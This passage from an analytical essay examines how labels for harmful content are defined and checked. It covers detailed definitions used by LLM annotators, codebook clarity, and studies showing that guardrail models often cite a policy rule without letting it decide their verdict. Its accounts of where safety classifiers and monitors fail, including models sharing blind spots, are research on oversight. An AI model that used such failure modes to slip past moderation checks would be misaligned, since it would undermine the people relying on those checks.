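| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Prevalence doesn't explain the difference, since these figures imply that the rarer label made up 17% to 21% of the labels in every group. The annotators with a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal feelings, and both groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Most published safety categories are about as short as that definition, so annotators who rely on them may largely be reporting their own views.

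Annotators need time to learn detailed guidelines. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 were 300 pages long. Annotators also still have to use their own judgement wherever the guidelines have a gap.

### A 300-line definition of harassment

Berlin and Swanda argue that no human labeller can keep such a detailed specification in mind, so they use language models to label the data. They work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells content moderation, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

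Each category has its own document, called a constitution. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. It defines harassment as requiring a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and a flowchart sets the order in which the model checks for them. The document also covers boundaries with neighbouring categories, worked examples, past rulings on difficult cases and how cautious to be when the evidence is unclear.

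Each conversation gets two labels per category. The intent label records whether someone tried to cause harm or obtain harmful material, and the content label records whether harmful material appeared. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the assistant refuses, only the intent label is positive. If a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse from it, only the content label is positive. A company that wants to investigate repeat abusers can act on the intent label, and the operator of a public chatbot can act on the content label.

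Berlin and Swanda improve each document in a loop:

1. Models from different companies label the same conversations.
2. Another model traces each disagreement to a passage in the document and drafts a change.
3. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change.
4. The models label the conversations again, to check that the change worked and didn't cause new problems.

To compare models with people, Berlin and Swanda used 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Three people and three models labelled the intent of each conversation using the same documents. On non-violent crime, the people disagreed with one another in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for the models. The gap was much smaller for harassment (43 and 38) and hate speech (23 and 14).

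A misunderstanding about piracy may explain most of the gap on non-violent crime. The human rate corresponds to 118 split conversations. Berlin and Swanda mention about 100 requests like "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", which three of their four annotators didn't flag, although the document lists piracy as a crime. If the annotator who flagged them was always among the three counted, these requests account for about 100 of the 118 splits, and the human rate on the remaining conversations would be about 62 per 1,000. A short briefing on piracy might have achieved much of what the models did. This disagreement was also about which crimes the category covers, not which speech act the user performed.

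Berlin and Swanda also compared six models on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, using first a paragraph-long definition and then the full document. They highlight that the document reduced disagreement by up to 57-fold. That figure comes from one of 30 comparisons, in which disagreements between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 about harassing intent fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. The median reduction was about fivefold, and the smallest was about 1.5-fold.

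Part of the reduction may come from flagging fewer conversations. If two models each flag 30 conversations in 1,000, they can disagree about up to 60, but if each flags 3, they can disagree about at most 6. Under the harassment document, models should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present. Some categories had very few positive cases when models used the documents, as few as 16 for harassment. Berlin and Swanda don't correct for chance, so their figures don't show how much of the reduction comes from this effect rather than from better agreement about what harassment is. They also haven't released the documents, so the results are hard for others to check.

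The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample and found that most of these cases were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same very long definition. When a user asked "how do people smoke meth?", GPT-5.4 classified it as an attempt to get help with drug use and Opus classified it as a request for information. The definition classifies "How do people pirate software?" as informational, but Berlin and Swanda thought it unclear whether this ruling extends to a more serious subject.

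### A vague codebook made clearer

Political scientists have a similar problem when they classify speeches and news reports. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 published studies. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled 100 texts per study, using the same codebooks (written definitions and coding rules).

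Agreement among the three people ranged from an alpha of −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning. The models agreed more with people in the studies where people agreed more with each other. In the seven studies where people agreed most, human alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an average alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with the people. In the other seven, human alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models averaged 0.29 to 0.44.

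The models matched people's labels least often on texts that people disagreed on. In the more reliable studies, they matched one person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed. With only two possible labels, that person is always in the majority when the other two disagree, so the models matched the majority label on about two-thirds of the disputed texts.

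Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the codebook for one task, on an adversary's domestic politics. They clarified the definitions, stated what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human coders. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

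This is only one task, and the human coders' improvement is hard to interpret because they had written the new codebook and already labelled the same texts. The models had done neither, so their improvement is better evidence that the wording helped.

Nakamura and colleagues also warn that a rule can raise agreement by forcing unclear texts into a category, for example by coding them all as 0. They suggest reporting a range instead. In the invented dataset of 1,000 chatbot replies used earlier, 400 replies were clearly unsafe and 200 were contested, so the share of unsafe replies would be between 40% and 60%.

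### Whether guardrails follow the policy they read

A detailed definition helps a guardrail only if the guardrail applies it. Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard read the policy at classification time, and developers have tried several ways to get models to follow it. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) trained a guardrail on 19 safety taxonomies and rewarded it for identifying both the correct verdict and the correct category. *SingGuard* found that a model doesn't always adapt to a new policy in its prompt, so it edited the rules in its training examples and recalculated the labels. The same text could then be safe under one policy and unsafe under another. In Suleymanov and colleagues' system, two models argue about a reply using retrieved passages of the policy, and a third decides.

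Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether such models follow the wording of a policy. They took texts that broke a policy and deleted only the rule each text broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned step by step. DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail built to read policies, did so only 36% of the time. Changing the order of the rules reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

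Li, Zhao and Xiao then built their own guardrail, LPG, which names the rules that a text violates. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested LPG by replacing the violated rule with one that permitted the same behaviour. LPG correctly identified the position of the relevant rule 91% to 95% of the time but changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. An auditor therefore can't assume that the rule a guardrail cites determined its verdict.

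For a stricter test, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios. In one set, for example, the rules might require a company to delete data within 90 days or to keep it for at least 90, and the scenarios might describe data kept for 30 days and for 400. Each rule permits one scenario and prohibits the other, so a guardrail has to combine the rule with the facts. LPG got all four combinations right in 1% of the sets, compared with 6.25% expected from random guessing. A general language model got none of the sets right when it had to answer immediately, but 74% of a sample of 40 when it could reason first. These rules depended on numbers, so the test doesn't show how well the models would apply a rule about recommendations or threats.

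*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used policies closer to those of a chatbot operator. It paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies and asked models to list every rule the conversation violated. The table shows how often two models gave exactly the right list.

| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% |
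| Exceptions and conditions added | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% |
| Rewritten with invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Exact match is a strict standard. If 3% of the benchmark's rule labels were wrong at random, even a perfect guardrail would match the full list for a 16-rule policy only about 61% of the time. But the drop in the second row still matters for detailed definitions, because they consist largely of exceptions and conditions. When gpt-oss-safeguard-120b judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already selected, its exact matches on those policies rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This may help explain why a smaller version of the same model did nearly as well as the strongest models in Berlin and Swanda's study, where it applied one category at a time to mostly clear conversations.

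Zhang, He and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 sometimes misread speech acts, mistaking claims the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else for claims the chatbot endorsed. A longer policy won't prevent this mistake unless the model applies the distinction between endorsing a claim and denying or attributing it.

Models can also have trouble keeping two criteria apart, which matters for Berlin and Swanda's separate intent and content labels. Zhang, Peng and Loftin asked four models to apply each of their criteria, harmful intention and facilitation, separately. On ToxicChat texts that should have received different verdicts under the two criteria, the models got both right only 6% to 17% of the time. For example, Llama marked "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" as unsafe under both, although the question contains no instructions. The correct answers came from another model's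 scores, but in a check of 200 texts, they matched the majority of five human annotators on 84% of texts for intention and 98% for facilitation.

### A rule for the ibuprofen reply

Suleymanov and colleagues imagine a healthcare company whose policy is "Allow general wellness explanations, but strictly refuse diagnostic prescriptions." This doesn't settle how to label "Many people find 400 mg of ibuprofen helps", since the reply could be a general explanation and isn't obviously a prescription. A company that permits information and prohibits recommendations could add a more specific rule:

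> If the user has described a symptom and the reply says that a named medicine helps with it or is used for it, the reply is a recommendation, however it is worded. Answering a question about a medicine the user has named is giving information, and so is any other statement about a medicine.

| User's message | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "I keep getting headaches. What can I do?" | "Many people find 400 mg of ibuprofen helps." | Recommendation |
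| "I keep getting headaches. What can I do?" | "Ibuprofen is a common treatment for headaches." | Recommendation |
| "I'm writing an article. What do people take for headaches?" | "Many people find 400 mg of ibuprofen helps." | Information |
| "I keep getting headaches. Does ibuprofen work?" | "Yes, many people find 400 mg helps." | Unclear |

Under the rule, both annotators would now mark the reply in the original example unsafe, even the one who reads it as a report, because the label no longer depends on how they read it. The same words are acceptable in the third case because the user hasn't described a symptom.

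In the fourth case, the first two sentences of the rule conflict. If the first takes priority, the assistant can't answer a simple factual question because the user mentioned a headache. If the second takes priority, a user can get a recommended dose by naming the drug. The company could count such an answer as information unless it includes a dose. "Yes, it does" would be acceptable and "Yes, many people find 400 mg helps" would not. But the assistant would also be unable to tell a user with a headache the maximum safe dose, and withholding that could be dangerous. The company would need another exception, and the *SafePyramid* results suggest that guardrails are much worse at applying policies with exceptions.

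Annotators could help find these conflicts by recording which sentence they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that they usually don't, so nobody can connect a label to the rule behind it. If half the annotators cited the first sentence in the fourth case and half cited the second, the company would know to fix the rule rather than retrain the annotators.

### Consistency and validity

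The main objection to this approach is that labels can be consistent and still be wrong. Researchers call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what they want to measure. Agreement between labels is evidence that they are reliable, but not that they are valid.

Berlin and Swanda's loop might miss a bias that the models share. Suppose three models each mislabel 10% of quoted threats as real ones. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 27% of the quotations, and the loop can find the problem. If they all mislabel the same 10%, they never disagree, and the loop finds nothing. Berlin and Swanda use models from three companies to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that models of the same generation may share biases from training. The risk is realistic for speech acts, since Arai and Ren found that language models tended to classify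 utterances as harsher acts than people did. Having people regularly label some of the texts the models agree on would help detect such a bias.

The definition may also be wrong. Berlin and Swanda's first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. It missed 65% of the HarmBench cases that humans had labelled as harassment, including requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 missed cases as harassment. Models that followed the document perfectly would have agreed with each other and still missed these cases. After several revisions, the document still missed 48%. Some of the remaining differences may be annotators' mistakes, but agreement between models can't show which.

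A definition may also classify a reply differently from how users understand it. Suppose the company decides instead that any statement about what "many people" do is information. Its annotators could then all agree that the ibuprofen reply is safe, while users with headaches still took it as advice.

A defender can reply that a policy is a decision about what to allow, so it doesn't have to match every hearer's interpretation. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) describes two research projects that define "protest" differently, one including rallies in support of a person or policy and the other excluding them. Neither definition is mistaken, but a model that applies its own definition could give the wrong labels for either project. Similarly, a company can define "recommendation" for its own purposes, and a reply that meets the definition breaks the policy even if some users would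 call it information. Röttger and colleagues add that a written rule makes the developer's choice visible, so other people can challenge it.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the labels don't reflect what everyone hears, but it doesn't show that the policy achieves its purpose. If the company prohibits recommendations because users might take an unsuitable medicine, it needs to ask users how they understand the replies its rule permits. If many of them hear advice, the labels are still correct under the policy, but the company can't honestly tell the public that its assistant never recommends medicines.

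The reply is also weaker when a definition favours one group's interpretation over another's. A town forum could classify "People like that should not be allowed in this town" as an opinion, and its moderators would then label the post consistently. The residents it targets might still reasonably read it as a call to drive them out. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing a single view can disregard marginalised people who had no part in the choice. The forum's owners are entitled to choose a definition, but they need a better reason for their choice than that it makes moderators agree.
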